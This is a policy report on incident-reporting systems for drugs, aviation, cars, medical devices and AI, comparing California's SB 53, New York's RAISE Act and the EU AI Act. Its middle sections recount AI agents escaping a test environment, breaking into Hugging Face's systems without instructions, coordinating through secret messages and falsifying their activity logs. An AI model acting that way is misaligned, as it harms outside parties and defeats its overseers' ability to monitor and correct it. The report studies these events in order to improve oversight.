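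Before the visits, doctors in the areas chosen for them sent 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctor-years. The visits added about 90 reports per 1,000 doctor-years, after statistical adjustment, and made reporting about ten times as frequent as it would otherwise have been (95% interval 3.8 to 27.5). The increase included important reports: those of serious side effects rose about sixfold, and those in which the drug was a likely cause rose almost ninefold.

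Even after a roughly tenfold increase, the visited doctors rarely reported, going from about one report per 130 years of practice to about one per ten. If every doctor attended, the doctors together spent about 11 hours in training for each extra report in the first year, not counting the trainers' time.

The effect was also largest in the first four months, although it remained statistically significant for a year. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled randomised trials and found the same decline. Four months after a workshop, the odds of a report were 17 times those in the comparison group, falling to 4 times at eight months and 3.1 times at sixteen. Telephone calls had a clear effect on total reports at four months and none afterwards.

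This fading is some evidence against the usual explanation, that training works by correcting mistaken beliefs. A doctor who has learned that minor side effects should be reported should still know it eight months later. Doctors in the Portuguese trial also received a reminder card and a reporting form during the visits, so the effect of these can't be separated from that of the teaching. Much of the gain may have come from reminding doctors that the channel existed.

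There is little reason to expect a tenfold rise elsewhere. The pooled odds ratio for all kinds of training was 4.7, but results varied widely between trials. Four of the five trials took place in Portugal, and the fifth, in Spain, found only 1.65 times as many reports. A Swedish trial of three letters sent to clinics over nine months found no clear effect.

Reporting also rises temporarily during programmes in single hospitals. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, a hospital produced 74 times as many reports as the comparison group during a campaign of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders, but the number then gradually fell. At the children's facility studied in *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance*, staff sent no spontaneous reports twelve months after the study period.

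Reporting may work better when it is part of somebody's regular job. According to *The effect of clinical pharmacists' intervention in adverse drug reaction reporting*, reports rose about tenfold as soon as clinical pharmacists at a Chinese hospital set up a reporting programme, then fell only slightly from the second month. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the Dutch project, where students found and reported what busy doctors had not reported. A legal duty is evidently not enough, since Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler (2026), in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists towards the spontaneous reporting*, note that underreporting persists in Switzerland even though the law requires reports.

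Another approach is to collect reports from patients as well as professionals. EU law obliges member states to encourage patients to report side effects and to give them a way to do it directly, as *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting by Patients in 12 European Countries* explains. Even so, Costa and colleagues found that patients submitted only 9% of all reports in 2014. Their reports are useful, though. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes a comparison of Yellow Card reports from 5,180 patients and 20,949 professionals between 2005 and 2007. A similar proportion of each group's reports were serious. Patients described their reactions in more detail and reported a different pattern of drugs and reactions, so a channel open only to professionals would have missed some of this information.

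### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

Pilots have a reason to stay silent that most patients don't, because an honest report may show that the pilot broke the rules. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses this by offering confidentiality and limited immunity. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms.

The FAA, which regulates American aviation, started its safety reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to share more if their regulator did not know who they were. Anyone can file a report, even about a near miss. Each form has a strip with the sender's identity, which NASA stamps with the time and returns as a receipt. NASA normally keeps no copy of the strip and deletes identifying details from the report. The FAA promises not to seek these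 reports or use them to punish anyone, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

The receipt matters if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, such as from radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove they reported the event in time. A pilot who has strayed off course therefore has both a selfish and a public-spirited reason to report it.

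This invites the objection that immunity shields wrongdoers. The FAA's conditions exclude the worst cases:

- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It must not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the job.
- The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

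NASA also screens incoming reports. It sends those about crimes to the Department of Justice and those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies to the FAA. It does not remove the names from these reports, and it tells people not to use the system for them.

These conditions answer most of the objection. The FAA gives up little by promising not to punish mistakes it would never have heard of without the report. The main drawback is that a careless pilot whom the FAA catches by other means can escape a penalty by having filed a report. The FAA regards filing as a sign of "a constructive attitude", but this is a charitable view because pilots also file to protect themselves. Even so, an official finding of a violation stays on the pilot's record and rules out another waiver for five years.

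It is harder to tell how much the immunity contributes. Eisenbraun asked in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) whether immunity was the system's "vital provision". Pilots get confidentiality, an independent recipient and a waiver of penalties together, so the volume of reports can't show which persuades them to report. In medicine, legal fears came up in fewer than a third of García-Abeijon and colleagues' studies, so immunity might have less effect there.

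### What is different about AI

None of these studies measured how people report AI failures, so we can only infer how their findings apply to AI. ECRI's survey suggests that even healthcare safety specialists find it hard to notice problems, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary chatbot users notice or what they do afterward.

People who take a pill know they have taken it, but a rejected loan applicant may receive only a letter from the bank that doesn't mention that software scored the application. The Lithuanian participants linked reactions to medicines by their timing, and some stopped a medicine and started it again to see what happened. A rejected applicant cannot run a similar test. A chatbot user can repeat a question, but the answer may vary by chance or because the company has changed the model, so a good second answer does not show that the bad first one was a rare error.

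Some AI harms are also invisible in any single case. If a hiring system favours men, a woman it rejects sees only her own rejection, which might be fair. She doesn't know how the system treated similar men, so she will not file a report if the form asks her to prove discrimination. People are also especially prone to indifference about these harms, meaning they believe one case adds nothing. That belief is especially damaging here because the pattern can be found only by collecting many reports that are unconvincing individually.

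Other harms build up slowly. Someone who relies on a chatbot for months and withdraws from friends or grows more convinced of a delusion may never experience anything that feels like an incident. California's form asks for the date of the event, but these harms may have no single date. The person affected may also be the last to recognise the harm, so a parent or partner may be more likely to report it. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families helped identify others.

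Even a user who is certain of the cause has to choose among a company, a regulator and a volunteer database. An American patient harmed by an error in an AI-drafted note might reasonably try the clinic, the software company, the FDA or ECRI. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents from the public. There are more places to report to now, but that does not make it easier to pick the right one. Many users may press the thumbs-down button and think they have reported the problem.

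Professionals have a further difficulty, because the software's mistake often involves one of their own. A doctor who signed an AI-drafted note without checking it, or a lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot had invented, cannot report the tool without admitting carelessness. Their position is closer to that of a pilot reporting their own error than to that of a doctor reporting a patient's bad reaction to a correctly prescribed drug. Employees of AI companies may also fear retaliation.

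Unlike a medicine, an AI product can include its own reporting form. With the user's consent, a button beside the answer could attach the conversation, the time and the model version to a report. This would solve the problem of missing forms and reduce the effort of reporting, but it would not help a borrower rejected by an AI system, who never sees the product.

### Designing for the public and for professionals

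The evidence favours spending on public awareness of the channel before spending on the form. People are best told about the channel when a system affects them, so a lender's refusal letter should inform the applicant that software helped make the decision and where to report a problem. A single address should accept all reports and forward them to the right agency, since users can't be expected to know which agency covers which product. The form should accept suspicions, allow a period of months instead of a date, and let relatives report. The staff who receive the report should handle its legal classification.

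Looser rules will bring in more mistaken reports, and someone has to read them. But demanding certainty from people who can see only their own case would exclude many of the harms that are most important to capture. The operator should also check who is reporting. If people who report AI harms resemble patients who report side effects, poorer and less educated users will be under-represented, and interviewing a sample of them would reveal more than waiting for them to report.

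For professionals, one training session is not enough. The workshop results suggest a reminder every few months, and the hospital evidence suggests naming a person whose job includes finding and reporting AI errors. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite studies in which electronic reporting tools increased reporting. The aviation system also saves effort by letting organisations send NASA copies of reports directly from their internal systems. A hospital could do the same with AI errors its staff have already recorded. People who report an error should also hear what happened to their report, which might persuade those who doubt that a single case matters.

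Professionals who report their own honest mistakes have a good claim to protection like a pilot's, preferably granted by a body that can't discipline them. Wei and Heim observe that learning from incidents and holding people responsible often require opposite designs, and may need separate systems. But copying the aviation terms exactly would be a mistake. The FAA can withdraw protection after an accident and still learn of it, because plane crashes are hard to hide. A clinician can easily leave an AI error out of the account of a patient's injury, so a channel that withdrew protection whenever someone was hurt would lose many of its most important reports. The channel could instead protect the reporter from professional penalties for an inadvertent error while leaving the patient's right to compensation untouched.

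The case for extending such a waiver to AI developers is much weaker. A company that keeps selling a product it knows is defective is not making an inadvertent mistake, and it could report every known fault just to escape the fines.

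## What companies must report, and what the rules leave out

New laws require developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents, whereas doctors, patients and chatbot users can usually choose whether to report a harm. But a company can comply fully with such a law and still not tell the government about a serious event. The law covers only events that meet its definition, and the company is the first to judge whether one does.

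### The events and the deadlines

California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the term to four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
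- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

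Most of the harms discussed so far fall outside this definition. If an AI scribe omits a patient's penicillin allergy and the patient nearly dies, the incident doesn't qualify, because it involves no theft of model weights, injures far fewer than 50 people, and doesn't involve the software escaping control or deceiving its developer. A chatbot that encourages one person's suicide probably doesn't qualify either, unless a court accepts that the developer had "lost control" of it, a phrase the law does not define. Legislators deliberately limited SB 53 to catastrophes, so a lack of reports to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, is not evidence that everyday harm is rare.

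The duty also applies only to companies that train frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that builds a medical scribe on someone else's model has no such duty under SB 53, although its customers will probably complain to it first. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on faulty products in which consumers reported problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. If AI users behave similarly, much of the evidence will go to companies that don't have to pass it on.

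Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report.

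New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but sets a tighter deadline. According to IRMI, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition of a reportable incident. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a version that covered events suggesting a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. During negotiations in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed giving companies 15 days to report and requiring a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief rule, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs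 watered down AI regs* (2025). But the amendment Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced the definition with California's, which excludes many of the events the deadline would have applied to.

The reasonable-belief rule helps when a company is unsure what happened, but not when everyone knows what happened and the event is not on the list.

The EU AI Act covers much smaller harms. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

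- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One patient's severe allergic reaction could qualify, as could unlawful discrimination by a hiring system, provided the system counts as high-risk. But the EU definition covers only harm that has already occurred, so it leaves out near misses, and it has no equivalent of California's clause on deception. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring without hurting anyone, the developer might have to report it to California but not to the EU.

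| Law | Events | Usual deadline | Special deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | The same |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | None in the act |

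### The Hugging Face hack

Just over six months after SB 53 took effect, an AI system acting on its own hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

On 13 May 2026, OpenAI agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe Hugging Face's servers, apparently for weaknesses. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, says an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered this in September. By then, OpenAI had disclosed one part of the episode, the theft of a user's credential. Researchers found no evidence that the probing led to a breach, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the later attack.

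The breach that drew attention came in July, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own.

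At a California legislative committee hearing on the attack on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but a weak answer, because an AI system attacking another company without instructions is not a routine cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

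OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it, asked California on 21 August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It also asked the state to make developers monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

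More facts emerged in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left secret messages for one another, that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. OpenAI could set these terms because the investigation was voluntary. A mandatory report might have disclosed the same facts sooner.

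Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". It also gives Cal OES no general power to widen that last definition by regulation. New York's new office, by contrast, has broad rulemaking authority and may impose additional reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so it could perhaps cover incidents the statute leaves out without waiting for the legislature.

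California legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public and that its practices were a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Two days later the state published recommendations that included expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only recommendations, and the definition stands until the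 legislature changes it.

### Testing the hack against the definition

Three of the four clauses are easy to rule out. The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so neither applies, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The clause on catastrophic risk requires that such a risk has materialized. The agents did two of the things the law lists, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and evading their developer's control, but the damage was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

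That leaves the clause on deception, which applies only if several conditions are all met. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions in July and concluded that it was uncertain whether all of them were met, but that arguably they were not.

**Did the agents use deceptive techniques to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring?** Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but public accounts did not yet show whether they had tried to hide it. The investigation published in late August makes the case much stronger, because an agent that fakes its activity log is deceiving whoever relies on the log. Snow gave his opinion before that report came out.

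**Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour?** KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena say the condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task inside a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading is better because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and a test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit that. If every evaluation counted, the clause would exclude much of what frontier models do before release, when their developers know least about them.

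**Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the hack did limited damage and fell far short of mass casualties. One could argue that the clause concerns what the event demonstrates about future risk, not how much harm it did. The agents coordinated an attack on an outside company and falsified their logs, showing two of the dangers the law names. But "materially" is vague, and this argument would not convince everyone.

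Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though the question is closer than his statement suggested. The way the clause combines its conditions also favours silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's lawyer gives each of the three conditions a 70% chance of being met, and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are met is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%

The lawyer could honestly advise that no report is due, even though each condition taken alone is more likely met than not.

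Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper problem with SB 53, which makes reporting depend on whether a model was being deceptive or whether an event points to a larger danger. This is often clear only after an investigation, which a report is supposed to make possible. If a developer decides that an event does not qualify, it sends no report, so officials have no information to check the decision against. In this case, they could form a view only because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and disclosed it publicly.

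Even a report would have contained little, because SB 53 requires only four brief items. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether similar incidents had preceded it. The probing in May shows why officials would need to know about earlier incidents.

### When the event does qualify

A clearer definition would not be enough, because companies can also comply badly with a duty that clearly applies to them. The longest record of this comes from medical devices. Most of what the FDA knows about device problems comes from reports that manufacturers must file by law. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that these make up 90% of the reports in its central database.

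Until 2019, the FDA exempted some devices from ordinary reporting and let their makers send it summaries that did not appear in MAUDE, the public database. A surgeon comparing two products in MAUDE might have judged the exempt one safer only because its reports were missing.

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's own, and explicitly allows this even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule could then comply fully without reporting anything to the state. New York's law requires developers that follow a federal rule instead to send the state a copy of what they report.

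Lalani and colleagues (2021) found that device manufacturers had also filed reports of patients' deaths under categories other than death, so anyone who counted only the reports marked as deaths would have missed them. The same mistake could matter under the EU AI Act, which gives a provider 10 days to report a death but 15 to report serious harm to someone's health. A regulator that searches the written descriptions will catch some errors that it would miss if it sorted reports by the category the company chose.

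Other reports arrive late, as Everhart and colleagues found in a 2025 *BMJ* study of manufacturers' filings to the FDA. To detect this, a regulator must know when the company learned of the event. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, but the only date the law requires in the report is that of the incident. Unless Cal OES also asks for the discovery date, it cannot tell from a report whether the developer met the deadline. New York will have the same problem with its 72-hour deadline. Adding a question about the discovery date to each state's form would fix this.

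A reporting duty that starts when a company discovers an incident also doesn't cover incidents the company fails to discover. After the Hugging Face hack, outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to malicious activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after an outside safety group had found it. A company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report than a careful one, without missing any deadline under SB 53.

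Companies sometimes exploit unclear wording. Wei and Heim report that when the American road-safety regulator's rules on disclosing defects were vague, car manufacturers denied that problems were safety-related. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems. Wei and Heim also cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws on data breaches. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Complaints are an indirect measure of harm, but the result suggests that a single exemption can have a large effect.

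### How much companies should have to report

The main argument for a broader reporting duty is that events that cause no harm are far more common than harmful ones, and officials can learn the same lessons from them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If companies had to report only deaths, officials would have very few cases to learn from, and would already know about most of them from the news.

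OpenAI's May incident illustrates the value and limits of a duty to report near misses. The company has said that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals from its agents. If it had been required to report those signals, an official might have asked, two months before the breach, what it was doing about them. But OpenAI did not detect the probing of Hugging Face at the time, so a duty to report could not have revealed it.

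There are also two drawbacks, and the first affects companies. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, says that OpenAI's proposals could protect established firms by forcing smaller rivals to pay for staff, monitoring technology and internal committees. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules.

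This objection has some force against compulsory monitoring and security, which OpenAI says have caused it "great cost and delays". It is much weaker against reporting, because telling the state about an event the company has already investigated takes a few hours of someone's time. SB 53 also applies only to developers that train models on an enormous scale, which few small start-ups can afford. The objection would be stronger if a state extended the reporting duty to every company that builds products on these models.

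Requiring companies to report near misses would also add work for the people who read the reports. Suppose an office receives ten reports of harm a year, and near misses are 300 times as common. A law that required companies to report all of them would add 3,000 reports. If each took two hours to review, the office would need three or four more full-time staff, which a state can afford. But 300 is an estimate from medicine. AI companies run automated monitors that can raise alerts far faster than people can check them, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the volume already burdens the companies' own reviewers. A law that made every alert reportable would move the backlog to the government.

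A broad duty to report could also discourage companies from testing, if they expect trouble for reporting what their tests uncover. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by skipping them. They would also allow companies to combine and anonymise some reports. Wei and Heim note a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

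Arnold and Llerena's general principle is that companies can be required to report more kinds of events when each report takes less work. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or expose a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. Companies could submit most of these reports at regular intervals and give urgent notice only of the most severe events. While an incident is still unfolding, a company could send a brief notice and supply the details later. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators adjust the list of reportable events and demand more information after a serious one.

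This seems better than the approach in SB 53, which sets a very high threshold for a very short report. Officials would receive more trivial reports, but they could dismiss each one in minutes, and they could ask about events that would otherwise go unreported.

OpenAI's own proposal is narrower, and understandably describes the kind of incident the company has just had. It covers conduct that "could" compromise another organisation, so it would include some near misses, and probably the probing in May. It would not cover a model that deceives its developer without touching anyone else's systems, or the harm a chatbot or hiring system does to people.

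*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise concludes that California must ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. It is harder to tell whether the government can get that information by placing legal duties on companies.

CSET examined reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and found that systems relying on only one or two kinds of reporting had gaps. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for example, missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET proposes combining three routes. Companies would have to report specified incidents, individuals and organisations could volunteer others, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an accessible way to report what they see. A central authority would set the minimum information every report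 must contain, which agencies could adapt to their own fields. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents, much as transport investigators do after a crash.

California already has something like all three, since the public can report to Cal OES and the law encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. But every report must concern a "critical safety incident". Hugging Face could have written to Cal OES on the day it found the intrusion, but if Snow was right, its report, like OpenAI's, would have fallen outside that definition. CSET's design makes sense only if the voluntary and public routes accept events that the mandatory one leaves out. California and New York both use the companies' definition in the public's form, which removes most of the benefit.

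Wei and Heim are more cautious and do not recommend one system. They say it is unclear whether AI laws should define incidents by their outcomes, by the system's behaviour, by breaches of procedure or with a list. They still conclude that thresholds need to be clear, and that voluntary channels should collect the near misses and flaws that mandates leave out. They also conclude that companies might report the most severe incidents in stages, with a quick first notice and details later.

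It is difficult to persuade AI companies to volunteer information. The usual model is aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs and which Wei and Heim say has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the American railways copied it, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. AI looks more like the railways. Developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no trade unions of the kind that help run some of aviation's other schemes.

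So companies should probably be required to report the most important near misses. A short list of behaviours would be easier to apply than California's clause on deception: an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, leaves a test environment, or disables or falsifies its developer's monitoring. A company can establish each of these from its records without first deciding what the model intended or how close the incident came to disaster. The Hugging Face hack would have met all three criteria, and OpenAI would have had to report it whether or not Hugging Face had noticed.

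## What happens to a report after it is sent

An office can lose a report even after receiving it. Staff have to record it, work out what it describes, connect it with similar reports and pass it to someone who can investigate, and the sender sees none of this. The best-documented failure comes from American road safety, where auditors traced more than a decade of warnings about one defect through the agency that should have acted on them.

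### The ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. The engine would shut off, and the power steering, power brakes and air bags would stop working. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, links the defect to more than 110 deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require recalls, had received information about the defect as early as 2003.

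In 2014 the public sent NHTSA nearly 78,000 complaints about vehicles, or about 330 per working day. One employee screened all of them. Other duties took up roughly half his time, so in an eight-hour day he had about 44 seconds for each complaint. He passed about 10% to eight specialised screeners, and NHTSA had no way to ensure that anyone looked at the other 90% again.

The online form made the screener's job harder. Drivers had to choose the affected parts from 18 options, which NHTSA did not define, and could not attach photographs or police reports. He estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong part and about 25% had too little detail to show whether there was a safety problem. One complaint from June 2005 stated only that a crash had destroyed a Chevrolet Cobalt and injured someone, and that the air bags had not opened. To judge whether they should have opened, NHTSA needed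 to know which side of the car was hit and whether the car had left the road.

NHTSA's contractors also introduced errors. In September 2003 a driver reported that a Saturn Ion's engine had cut out three times when the driver's knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. The contractors filed this under headlight switches and "Unknown or Other", where nobody searching for ignition faults would find it. GM's filings about the switch were also spread across several categories, including steering.

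NHTSA also failed to act on clear warnings, so better forms and filing would not have been enough. In 2007 two employees read a report in which a Wisconsin state trooper identified the ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed in a fatal crash, but neither recorded the connection. NHTSA's own crash investigators reached a similar conclusion and said they had sent it to the defects office, but the office told the auditors that its staff never reviewed it. In 2010 two employees read the findings on another Cobalt crash, and neither reported them. One said that screening was not his job. The other said he would have noted only problems in his own area, which did not include air bags.

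Some reports also went unread because of a software problem. In 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's text-sorting program couldn't read. The auditors later found 13 of GM's reports from 2012 and 2013 that may have concerned the switch. Staff had reviewed only one of them before the recall, and they didn't notice the file problem until after it.

Even when a screener did recognize a pattern, the warning did not lead to an investigation. In September 2007, one screener proposed investigating air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel declined in November but asked for continued monitoring. The screener assigned to do this left in 2008, and the division chief never reassigned the work.

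Rejections like this also affected what screeners later proposed. One screener told the auditors he had not proposed investigating a car whose hood flew open on the road, because earlier proposals about hood latches had not led to investigations. Of 56 proposals concerning light vehicles in 2013, NHTSA did not investigate 32, and for 18 of those it recorded no reason that could guide screeners' later proposals.

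The auditors knew in hindsight which defect to look for, whereas NHTSA's staff had 9,266 complaints about the recalled models over 11 years, of which 72 mentioned an injury and three a death. Missing the June 2005 complaint, which gave little detail, is forgivable, but missing the trooper's report is much harder to excuse because it named the part and explained how it could have disabled the air bags.

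The audit also doesn't show how many other serious problems were among the complaints NHTSA set aside. An agency can estimate this by asking experts to reread a random sample. Suppose they reread 500 of the roughly 70,000 complaints set aside in 2014 and decided that 10, or 2%, deserved attention. At that rate, the agency would be setting aside about 1,400 such complaints a year, although with so small a sample the true figure could be from about 700 to 2,600. Rereading 500 short complaints takes a few days, and an AI reporting channel could start doing this in its first month.

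NHTSA began reorganising its defects office in 2016, and by 2021 had increased the staff of the relevant divisions from 54 to 88. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) examines the results and reports that 43% of complaints in 2019 (32,482 of 75,267) raised issues needing further substantive review. The earlier figure was 10%, though the two may not measure quite the same thing.

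The number of investigations barely changed, however, and they were slow. The auditors sampled 35 investigations and found that 33 had missed their time targets. Preliminary evaluations in the 2018–19 sample had been open for 617 days on average, against a target of 120. The score that staff were supposed to use to set priorities was missing from 41% of the agency's records of potential defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks. In NHTSA's defence, manufacturers often recall a car after informal discussions, before any investigation opens. Still, the extra staff seem to have moved part of the backlog from the first reading to the investigation.

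### Reports about AI medical devices

The closest AI equivalent is MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies reports about devices that use AI. Its data cover 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The abstract's figure of approximately 950 devices is the number the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

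Most of the reports concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Most AI devices had no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse events on record for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, while manufacturers had recalled 5.8%. At least some recalled devices therefore had no adverse event on record.

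The reports that did arrive often lacked basic facts. All 943 lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, the figures were 90%, 22% and 13%. The difference may have more to do with the glucose monitor than with a special weakness of reporting on AI, which is how Babic and colleagues treat it. The monitor is sold directly to consumers and accounts for 275 of the reports, and people at home are probably less likely than hospital staff to complete every field.

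Facts missing from a report are hard to recover later. The glucose monitor's manufacturer noted in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and in another that the user had never answered its messages.

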